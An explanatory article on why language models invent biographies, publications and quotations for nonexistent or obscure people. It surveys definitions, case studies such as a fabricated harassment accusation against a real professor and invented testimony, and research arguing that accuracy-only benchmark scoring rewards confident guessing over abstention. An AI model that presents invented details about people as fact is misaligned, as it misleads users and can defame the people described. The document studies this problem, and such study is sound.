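# Why Language Models Invent Biographies and Publications for People Who Do Not Exist

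## How a language model answers a question about a person

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue a piece of writing from a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people often ask them who somebody is. If the person is famous, the reply is usually accurate. If the person does not exist, or is barely mentioned in the text the model learned from, the model may still invent a birthplace and a full career, with degrees, posts, prizes and books. Researchers call this "hallucination", their general term for false statements that a model presents as fact.

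Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI, tested two models with a made-up name in *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a lecture for a general audience (Karpathy, 2025). He asked Falcon 7B, a small model that was already a few years old, "Who is Orson Kovats?" It first described Kovats as an American author and science fiction writer. When he repeated the question, it described a character from a 1950s television show, and then a former minor league baseball player. Karpathy then tried the ChatGPT of early 2025, which began to search the web. When he told it not to use any tools, it answered that the name did not seem to belong to anyone it knew of.

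### From text to reply

Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks of text, each with an ID number. According to Karpathy, GPT-4 has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. The text "hello world" becomes two tokens, and so does "helloworld", but the second is split after the "h". A rare surname usually breaks into several tokens, so no single entry in the vocabulary stands for the person.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding program draws one of them at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and starts again. This drawing is called sampling. The probability of a whole reply w₁ … wₙ to a question q is therefore a product:

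P(w₁ … wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

To use made-up numbers, when the reply reaches Kovats's occupation, the model might give a probability of 0.3 to "writer", 0.2 to "player" and 0.1 to "character", and divide the rest among many others. No occupation has a probability above one half, so ten runs will give several different lives. For Tom Cruise, nearly all of the probability is on "actor", and the runs give the same occupation. The formula also makes each token depend on all the earlier ones, so once "writer" has been drawn, books become likely and batting averages do not. Before the draw, developers can use a setting called temperature to make the probabilities more concentrated or more even. At the lowest setting, the program always takes the most likely token, so Kovats would get the same life every time, but it would still be invented.

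The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model processes passages from a huge collection of text, and the training process adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. One public collection, FineWeb, holds about 44 terabytes of filtered web text, or some 15 trillion tokens, and Karpathy considers it fairly representative of what companies use. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in the style of its training text and may well follow a question with more questions.

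Post-training uses example conversations and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. A conversation is still one long sequence of tokens, with special markers to show whose turn it is, and the assistant's answer is still a continuation of that sequence, but the model now continues in the manner of the example answers. Karpathy suggests thinking of the reply as a simulation of the people the company hired to write those examples, who could look up anyone they had not heard of.

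A language model can draw facts from its weights or from text in front of it that the user pasted or a search fetched. Karpathy compares facts in the weights to something one read a month ago, where what came up often has stuck and what came up once or twice is faint or gone. To search, the model produces a special marker and a query. The surrounding program then stops the sampling, runs the query and copies the results into the sequence, and the model continues from there. For Kovats, the search found pages about several people who might be meant. Searching helps, but it also passes on errors in the pages found. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recalls that Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

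### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no basis in anything the model learned or received. The second condition matters for people who do not exist. No real career contradicts "Orson Kovats played minor league baseball," because there is no Orson Kovats, but it is still a hallucination because the model has no basis for it. An abstention is a reply that declines to give the requested fact, such as "I don't know who that person is."

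Researchers disagree on what counts as a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in their lecture notes *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, include any false information that a language model outputs. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for wrong answers that show no sign of doubt. A wrong reply such as "I'm not sure, but he may have been a baseball player" is a hallucination under the lecture notes' definition but not under Kim and colleagues'. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also questioned 24 of the papers' first authors. All but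 one thought that hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so.

This makes hallucination rates, the share of replies that contain invention, hard to compare without knowing the counting rule. Kim and colleagues put each question to a model in many wordings and settings, then label the question rather than each reply. If no version produces the right answer but at least one produces "I don't know", the question counts as uncertainty rather than hallucination, even if the original wording produced a confident falsehood. A model that invents a life for Kovats in nine replies and answers "I don't know" in the tenth would not be counted as hallucinating on that question. This rule may be sensible for studying whether a model can be brought to admit ignorance, but a user who asks only once can still receive the false biography.

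Some writers object to the word "hallucination" because in psychiatry it means a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, make this point and prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for the false memories with which some patients fill gaps, without intending to deceive or knowing they are wrong. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree, but add that a model which repeats an error from its training text is misinformed rather than confabulating. The US standards agency NIST has also adopted "confabulation", and notes the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" both attribute human traits to software. The same complaint arguably applies to "confabulation", since *Confabulation* (2024) acknowledges that it and "hallucination" are both analogies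 borrowed from psychiatry. In one survey cited by Kim and colleagues, 40.46% of researchers favored "fabrication", though to many people it suggests intent.

Researchers define "confabulation" differently, which weakens the case for using the word. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. Its example is a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the word for errors that no rewording or change of settings can correct. Because the sotorasib model is sometimes right, they would call its wrong answers "semantic illusions" instead. Kovats's three invented biographies fit both definitions, but many other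 errors fit only one, which is a fair reason to keep the older, vaguer word "hallucination".

### Invented people, obscure people and invented experts

Discussions of made-up biographies often run together three situations in which a correct reply looks quite different.

OpenAI (2025), in the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Kovats is an invented person, so a question about where Kovats studied has no right answer, and abstaining is the best possible result. A good reply would be that the model has no information about anyone of that name, perhaps with a question about the spelling or where the user came across it. A model's weights are not enough to support the claim "There is no such person,"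 because most living people appear in no training text. Karpathy said only that he did not think Kovats existed.

An obscure person is a real one about whom the model has learned few facts or none, so questions about them do have right answers. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. None had the right title or the right year, which was 2001. Kalai is only mildly obscure, since he is a researcher with a public record,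 and all three titles suit his field. A model can learn roughly who a person is without learning particular facts about them.

For an obscure real person, a model can reply correctly by giving the true fact or by abstaining, but denying that the person exists would be a new error. A guess at a real person's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, and a guess at a profession far more often, so scores on obscure people mix knowledge with luck. Biographical guesses about invented people are never right. But a test made up only of invented people rewards only abstention, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would get full marks. Without running both kinds of test, researchers can infer little about one from the results of the other.

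Sometimes a user asks for an expert to quote, or for a source to back a claim, without giving a name, and the model invents one. Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, described what looks like an example on Techdirt in June 2026. Over two months, a site called News-USA Today had quoted five EFF experts who do not exist, including a Sarah Chen and a Mikko Kopponen. There are surely real women called Sarah Chen, a name that appears remarkably often in text written by models, but none of them is the expert in the article. Richman attributes the quotations to AI-written news, which is plausible, but he does not show which model anyone used or what they typed into it.

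A correct reply to this kind of request names a real person with the relevant expertise, and any quotation must be something that person really said. A cited publication must exist and support the claim. Attributing an invented quotation to a real professor is as incorrect as naming Sarah Chen. Abstention is again acceptable. The model can say that it has no suitable name to offer, or describe what sort of specialist to look for. Unlike the Kovats question, the request contains no unfamiliar name that could trigger abstention, because the name first appears in the model's own reply.

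None of this applies to fiction that the user has asked for. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and holds that supplying them is not lying because the user does not expect the truth. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes sincere assertions, which put something forward as true, from performative ones, which both sides know do not. If a novelist asks for a biography of an imaginary botanist, the result is not a hallucination. If somebody later pastes it into an encyclopedia, that person is presenting a falsehood as fact. Some requests are less clear, such as one for "a news story with expert quotes". The user may want a template to fill in or a story to publish, and a reply that marks its quotations as placeholders is safe either way.

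### From the name to the invented life

Before anyone asks "Who is Orson Kovats?", training has already set how readily the model gives an answer or says "I don't know". Activity inside the model differs between familiar and unfamiliar names, and this difference can make the model more likely to abstain, though it does not always do so. The wording of the question also affects the reply. "Where did Orson Kovats study?" presupposes that he exists and studied somewhere, while "Have you heard of Orson Kovats?" leaves both open. If the model starts a biography, it has no facts from which to supply an occupation, a place or dates. It still assigns a probability to every possible next token, so sampling continues and produces details that fit the name, the question and the reply so far.

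## What invented biographies contain

The most detailed published list of such inventions concerns a real man, Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. He has a public record but is not a celebrity, and he knows of nobody else with his name. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) sent "biography of Martin Monperrus" to models from several providers and checked every claim in the replies himself. Because he is real, readers can see how far off each wrong answer is.

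### One researcher, 33 biographies

The errors about his education and first research post are the easiest to set beside the truth.

| Detail | Wrong answers | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 1978 (GPT-4, gpt-oss-20b) | 1981 |
| Doctoral school | Lille (Qwen3-32B), Bordeaux (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | Rennes 1 |
| Year of doctorate | 2007 (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-32B), 2009 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4) | 2008 |
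| Thesis topic | Aspect-oriented programming (Gemini 1.5 Flash), genetic algorithms (Qwen3-32B), debugging (Gemini 3 Pro), program analysis (Grok 3) | Model-driven software engineering |
| Supervisor | Mireille Ducassé (Grok 4) | Jean-Marc Jézéquel |
| Postdoctoral post | McGill (Gemini 3 Pro), INRIA (Grok 4), Lille and Rennes (DeepSeek R1), Gothenburg (DeepSeek V3.1) | TU Darmstadt |

The models also got Monperrus's later career wrong. GPT-4o listed Paris-Saclay as an affiliation, and o1-mini listed EPFL in Lausanne. Five models supplied research groups with acronyms, such as an Automated Software Engineering Laboratory (ASE) and a Software Improvement Technology group (SWIT). Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a "Software Reliability and Transformation" team the acronym STAMP, which does not match its initials. Two models credited him with GenProg, a well-known bug-repair program that other researchers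 wrote. DeepSeek V3.1 credited him with RepairThemAll, which his former students wrote, and Grok 3 credited him with "AstOrGen", but the program he wrote is called Astor. Three models listed him as a European Research Council laureate. Grok 4 added the title of ACM Distinguished Scientist, some best-paper awards and a hobby, photography, which Monperrus says is not among his many interests.

Most of these wrong answers are close to the truth. Every wrong year for Monperrus's doctorate is off by one, and both wrong doctoral schools are French universities. The thesis topics are all in computer science. Some answers put a correct detail in the wrong part of his biography. DeepSeek R1, for example, placed his postdoctoral work at Rennes, where he had earned his doctorate. The other postdoctoral answers are further off, with McGill in Canada and Gothenburg in Sweden, when the real post was in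 Germany. Information a model has learned about his field and country narrows the plausible answers even when the fact itself is missing. Someone who knew French computer science but not Monperrus would have little reason to doubt most of these answers.

Larger tests on real subjects have found similar results. *FactNet* (2026), a very large collection of facts for testing models, breaks down models' wrong answers by type. In 34% of those answers the model confused related entities, in 28% it substituted a date, such as a death date for a birth date, and in 24% it distorted a value such as a number. The questions covered many kinds of entity, not only people.

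*Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared facts that a model generated about philosophers with two public databases, Wikidata and DBpedia. The share that matched neither database ranged from 40.4% for country of citizenship to 89.6% for who had influenced the philosopher. Some mismatches were small errors, such as giving Kuno Fischer's birth year correctly as 1824 but the month as April instead of July. Others may not be errors. The model named Franz Brentano as an influence on Carl Stumpf, whereas Wikidata lists Bernard Bolzano, but Brentano was Stumpf's teacher. Because facts missing from the databases count as mismatches, the 89.6% figure probably overstates how often the model was wrong.

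Thirteen models made no errors about Monperrus, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, as well as the older and smaller GPT-4o mini. Another 13 made between one and five errors. The remaining seven made seven or more, with the most from Grok 4 (9) and gpt-oss-20b (at least 10).

These results are not a reliable ranking of the models, because each model gave only one reply. GPT-5.1 made two errors, for example, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made none. Monperrus also did not specify a length, and a shorter reply has fewer chances to be wrong. The longest reply, from gpt-oss-20b, had the most errors and was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, which had none. Monperrus thinks that smaller models may invent more specifics, though he wants further investigation. His own results are mixed, since the tiny Gemma 3 1B made only two errors.

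Another model, Qwen3-235B, returned a statement that there was no widely recognized figure of that name. Monperrus accepts the statement as true but considers the lack of a biography another kind of failure. Under OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, this response is still better than a confident wrong answer.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Monperrus writes of 29 models but lists 33, and he gives GPT-4 eight errors in the text but seven in the table. A bigger problem for anyone interested in the content of the errors is that the table counts at least 96, and he describes only about half of them, including none of o4-mini's seven or Kimi K2's eight. Near misses could make up a smaller share of all the errors than of those he chose to describe.

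### Better careers and invented families

People noticed the false honors soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT repeatedly credited a Prospect columnist with a master's from Harvard or a doctorate from MIT. The columnist had taught at both universities but held only a bachelor's degree, and called the change an "upgrade". ChatGPT also gave some of the columnist's friends MacArthur fellowships, and several who teach computer science Nobel prizes, although there is no Nobel prize in that subject.

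In *Why ChatGPT lies about me*, Bernoff reports that ChatGPT gave him a Harvard MBA he does not have and said he had contributed to *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times*, which had only quoted him. According to Futurism, ChatGPT correctly stated that the economist Gary Smith held a post at Pomona College, but falsely added that he had consulted for the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund and received a Founder's Award from Claremont Graduate University in 2010. The inflated details are again close to true ones. For example, a university where someone taught is listed as the one that gave them a degree, and a newspaper that quoted someone is listed as one they wrote for.

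Some invented details are far from the truth. *Who is the bigger liar?* (2023) is by a writer from New Jersey who attended Lafayette College in Pennsylvania. ChatGPT said the writer was born in Essex, England, eight years before the actual birth year, and had a degree in French and German from Sheffield. In *AI hallucinations*, Leddy (2023) reports being falsely credited with a doctorate from Berkeley, a $100,000 poetry prize and two real books by other people. His wife, a composer and string player, was described as a world-famous pianist.

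The invented biographies also cover private life. Those in the *Prospect* experiment gave almost everyone a spouse and two children, including people who were single, and some ended in an early death. In Futurism's *Down the AI-sle*, Gemini and ChatGPT sometimes declined to answer questions about journalists' marriages and sometimes invented a partner. One contributor's supposed spouse was an Austrian composer with the same surname. For another contributor, Joe Wilkins, ChatGPT described a professor with a memoir, several poetry collections and two children. It may have confused him with a real poet and professor of that name rather than invented the details.

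Invented biographies can also contain accusations. In 2023 a lawyer reportedly asked ChatGPT for a list of legal scholars who had committed sexual harassment, and the reply included Jonathan Turley of George Washington University. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT cooks up fake sexual harassment scandal and names real law professor*, the reply placed the alleged assault on a trip he never took, while he was supposedly working at a school where he never taught. The reply cited a *Washington Post* report that does not exist.

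All these stories come from people who found something worth publishing, so they show what can happen but not how often. Most of them concern versions of ChatGPT from 2023.

### Real settings, invented events

Herb Lin, a cybersecurity policy scholar at Stanford, has a far larger public record than Monperrus. In *Errors From ChatGPT*, Lin (2023) printed a whole conversation about himself with his corrections. When he asked for a reference showing that he had advocated strong passwords, as he supposedly had, ChatGPT cited testimony to a House science committee in 2016 and supplied a quotation about weak and reused passwords. Lin had never testified to that committee, though a hearing with the title ChatGPT gave took place in January 2016, and one witness mentioned the value of strong passwords in writing.

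ChatGPT then credited Lin with a 2018 article about diversity in the cybersecurity workforce. When asked which article, it apologized and offered one from 2017, co-written with Greg Shannon, with page numbers in a real journal. No such article exists. Lin's only stated link with Shannon is a LinkedIn connection, and the two have never written anything together. ChatGPT also described testimony to the Senate intelligence committee on 9 February 2016. The committee did hold a hearing that day, but the witnesses were the heads of intelligence agencies, and the document number in the citation belongs to a hearing on cosmetics. Little (2023), in *ChatGPT makes stuff up*, reports that ChatGPT similarly credited invented reviews of his book to real, well-suited reviewers.

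ChatGPT was right that Lin favors strong passwords and a diverse workforce, but it invented the occasions on which he supposedly said so. It mentioned none of the four times he had actually testified since 2015. The invented testimony was plausible enough that Lin briefly wondered whether he had given it.

When a model writes in the person's own voice, invented events can take up most of the text. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) examined a book of 366 daily entries about her own life, drafted mostly with ChatGPT in 2025. The models received a template, two sample entries with personal facts, and a quotation for the day, but not her memoirs. An AI auditor compared the main scene of each entry with those memoirs and other records, and could confirm only 12. It classified 227 scenes as inventions built around a real person or setting and found no basis in the records for another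 108. The records contradicted the other 19.

The headline figure is 354 failures in 366, but only the 19 contradictions (5.2%) count as shown to be false, because a scene that nobody recorded may still have happened. Several of the contradictions look close to the truth. Renze had lived on a sailboat in Mexico, but the entries have her sailing across oceans and preparing to leave for New Zealand. She had survived a serious car accident as a teenager, but in other entries a car hits her as an adult. Two entries mention a trip with "the kids", though she has no children. Some of these errors recur months apart in the book.

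The figure of 227 is less certain than it looks. Two other AI raters, each with a sample of 60 entries, put the share of invented scenes in real settings at 43% and 82%. Another, which saw only short excerpts from the records, put it at 27% (16 of 60). All of them found that hardly any scene could be confirmed.

Renze repeated the exercise in August 2026 with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, and raters confirmed none of the 120 new scenes. When GPT-5.4 received excerpts from her records and an instruction to use only what they supported, raters confirmed 10 of 60 scenes. The original task may overstate the problem, since a model that must write an anecdote every day with almost none to work from can only invent or decline. The exercise also covers only one person's life, as with Monperrus.

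### When there is no life behind the name

Documented replies about people who never existed are much scarcer. Leddy found that ChatGPT treated Lillian Mountweazel, a fictitious photographer from a 1975 encyclopedia, as a real person. He also asked about Edwin Mullhouse, a boy writer in a novel by Steven Millhauser. In the novel, Edwin's friend Jeffrey Cartwright recounts his life. ChatGPT kept the boy's early death and the friend's memoir but attributed them to a novel called "The Breakthrough" by Jonathan Safran Foer. It also renamed the friend Jeffrey Eugenides, who is a real novelist. Both Mountweazel and Mullhouse already appeared in published text, so neither is as clear a test as a name made up for the purpose.

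Other invented people first appear in the model's reply or in print. In 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried an insert that quoted a "Dr. Jennifer Campos". According to Techdirt's *Whoops*, she was supposedly a professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado with a 2023 paper in the *Journal of Contemporary Ethnography*. Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap (Updated x2)* (2025) quotes the insert's writer admitting that AI had produced its reading list. AI probably produced Campos too, though the admission does not cover her. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) tested models on the co-authors of real scholars. One reply offered five names as an example from "a hypothetical search" and told the user to check them.

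The post, university and dated paper given to Campos are the same kinds of detail that the models got wrong for Monperrus. But her chair in leisure studies cannot be nearly correct, because she has no real career to compare it with. Researchers can only check whether the details fit the name and each other. That would require a large set of replies about invented people, sorted by type of detail, which the existing tests do not provide.

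Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models*, come closest to measuring what invented biographies contain. They asked four small open models for biographies under 77 false names and found that a model's replies to a given request tended to be either all correct or all incorrect. But they labeled each reply as a whole, not individual details such as schools or prizes. Most of the names were altered versions of real ones: 58% were respellings such as "Albert Einstan", and 35% recombined parts, as in "Donald Robinette Biden Jr." A model that calls Einstan a German-born physicist may have treated the name as a typo for Einstein rather than invented a biography.

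Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, tested nine models with fictional authorities such as "Professor Eleanor Vance". The test also included invented accords and technical terms, and the published scores do not separate results for these from results for the invented people. *HalluLens* (2025) uses invented businesses, events and product brands, and measures only whether a model accepts that they exist. *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within* (2024) produced 431 fabricated biographies by pairing little-known names with the wrong jobs. It used them to test hallucination detectors but did not count what the biographies contained.

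## Why training produces guesses instead of admissions of ignorance

A model that has learned a researcher's field but not the title of his thesis could say that it does not know the title, yet models so often guess one instead. Kalai and colleagues explain this in two parts. Pretraining pushes a base model to guess, even if its training text contains no errors. Post-training then leaves much of the guessing in place, because most of the tests that developers care about give no credit for "I don't know". The argument first appeared in a 2025 preprint. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised it for *Nature* and added experiments. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, so they are partly describing their own employer's practice.

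### Why a base model guesses

Pretraining aims to match the probabilities of text in general, including text the model has not seen. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that comes close to this aim after training on a limited amount of text must make some errors. Their proof relates generating text to the easier task of telling valid statements from false ones. A program could avoid false statements by answering "I don't know" to everything or by only repeating documents from an error-free collection, but it would be a poor model of language.

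They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. In their examples, "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" belongs to V, and so does "I don't know Zdan's birthday". A wrong date for either person would belong to E. They then imagine a test that asks of each item, "Is this valid?" Half of the items come from the same source as the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are random picks from E. A base model can take this test without further training, since it already gives every statement a probability. A probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E, counts as a "yes". The main result is:

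err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the model's error rate, the probability that a statement it generates belongs to E.
- err_iiv is the share of items it gets wrong in the is-it-valid test.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. For birthdays it is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the 1/|E| threshold and the total probability of those same statements in real text.

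The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. Any particular false statement has only a 1/(2|E|) chance of appearing as an item, but a model that answers "yes" to it generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. The model can also wrongly answer "no" to valid statements because it gives them too little probability. If it is well calibrated, it must still put about as much total probability below the threshold as real text does. Valid statements below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest goes to errors.

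Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model always names a date for people whose birthdays never appeared in training, and gives all 365 dates equal probability. No statement reaches the threshold, so the model answers "no" to every item and is wrong on half of them. The bound gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0, or about 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

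The same model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know." But if the training text states birthdays and hardly ever admits ignorance of them, that answer would match the text very badly, so δ would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to zero. A model that never errs on facts like these must therefore be badly calibrated.

Pretraining discourages poor calibration. It minimizes cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the text that came next. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much total probability, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct the excess. OpenAI found that its GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards.

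### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how often a base model will have to guess, Kalai and colleagues count the facts that appear exactly once in training, which they call singletons. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about somebody whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, perhaps because it comes from an obituary. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, the next statement from the same source has an estimated 20% chance of being about somebody whose birthday is missing from the collection. The share of singletons is therefore a gauge of how often the model will face birthdays it never saw, and most of its guessing happens on these.

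For facts that follow no pattern, the bound becomes:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if it varies). The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million examples, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the term that depends on N is 0.90, so the bound is negative and any error rate satisfies it. In the same setting, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher bound. They also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship.

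The theorem covers obscure real people, because it assumes that users ask about the same mix of people as the training text describes. That mix excludes an invented person such as Orson Kovats. Training still pushes a base model to give him a birthday, as it does for obscure people, because text that raises the question of a birthday usually goes on to give one.

The theorem only partly explains Kalai's own case. His birthday is the sort of fact that few pages mention. His dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, is a publication, and publications tend to appear many times over on web pages, CVs and reference lists. By the singleton argument, models should seldom get them wrong, yet false references are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reply that the singleton rate is only a lower bound, and that models may also get titles wrong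 because a neural network stores them less reliably than a database would. This is reasonable, but it means the singleton rate explains invented birthdays much better than invented publications.

The theorem also does not determine how confident each guess will be. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured this by training small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. "James Frida Zhu", for example, came from Shanghai and had a degree in statistics. The models learned in stages. At first they learned only how common each answer was, so they gave every person the same odds of coming from Shanghai. Performance then stalled for a period whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. After that, the models began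 to link individual names to facts.

Zucchet and colleagues also gave the models names that had never appeared in training. The best possible prediction for a stranger is the general odds of each answer, and early in training the models came close to it. Once they began to learn individuals, they also became overconfident about strangers, favoring particular wrong answers, though with less confidence than they showed for people they had learned. The strangers were equivalent to invented people for these models, so the experiment is closer to the Kovats question than the theorem is. But the models had only 44 million parameters apart from their token embeddings, saw nothing except biographies and had no way to abstain, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot would do the same.

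### How tests score "I don't know"

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual scoring of tests discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 strangers, a model that always guesses would average about 3 right answers and 997 wrong ones, and would outscore a model that always admits ignorance. The guess must also be specific. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, but "sometime in autumn" would score 0 on a test that requires the exact day.

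Suppose instead that an error costs t/(1 − t) points, for some threshold t between 0 and 1, while "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score of a guess is now p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). Multiplying by 1 − t and simplifying leaves p − t, so guessing pays only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The *Nature* version has 3.)

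| Reply | Chance of being right | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random birthday | 1/365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| Birthday, month known | about 1/30 | 0.03 | −2.87 |
| Likely answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Answer at the threshold | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Near-certain answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 |

A biographical guess about an invented person has no chance of being correct, so it scores no better than abstaining, even under the usual scoring. The reward for guessing must therefore come from tests about real people and things. The habit carries over to invented people to the extent that a model treats a question about an unfamiliar name as just another hard question.

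Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that guesses more, as two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions on many subjects, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly, got 76.8% wrong and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2, both worse than the zero earned by always abstaining. When instructed to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of the questions. Its correct answers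 rose by about 6 percentage points and its errors by about 56, so most of its earlier abstentions had avoided errors.

Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models, with and without a safeguard that abstains when two of a model's replies disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, which gives a developer a reason to leave it out. When the scoring was stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 points or more per error, even though the instructions told them how abstaining would count. Stating the penalty is evidently not enough to stop current models from guessing too much.

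### Objections and replies

Several writers have argued that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of base models, if at all. A program that had a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated, as the bound requires, but an assistant doesn't need to reproduce the statistics of the web. The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish how much useful knowledge a practical assistant would have to withhold to get its errors close to zero.

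In a companion post, Kalai and colleagues argue that even better models will never reach 100% accuracy, because some questions, such as the date of an unlisted birthday, have no answer that a model could find, whatever its size and however well it searches. False statements in the training text make matters worse, but the bound predicts errors even when the text is perfectly clean. The argument applies to any model that fits the probabilities of a language, whether or not it produces one word at a time.

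Their notion of truth is more open to question. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 paper extends, does not define truth separately and counts as fact whatever the source of the documents can contain. If the source is Wikipedia, a correct birthday that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination. "Hallucination" here is closer to "has no basis in what the model learned" than to "is false". The difference matters little for invented people, whose biographies are both baseless and false.

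Biographies also fit the theory poorly because it counts a whole reply as an error if any part is false. A biography with one wrong year counts the same as one that is entirely invented. If a biography has ten details, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, it has about a 65% chance of containing an error. Kalai and colleagues accept that degrees of hallucination would be more natural here. They also concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves no room for hedged answers, and that real users rarely state what level of confidence they want.

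The claim about tests has weaker support than the theorem, because the experiments show only which systems a scoring rule favors, not whether developers made their models guess by following such rules. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. Other rewards in post-training, such as a preference for long, detailed answers, may also matter.

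### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Post-training can also teach the model more directly to make things up. Fine-tuning, usually the first step, trains the base model on example questions and answers. The people who write the answers can look things up, so an answer about an obscure chemist may describe a career that the base model never learned about. Training on that answer makes the model more likely to give those details, but it may also make the model more likely to confidently invent a career for other unfamiliar names.

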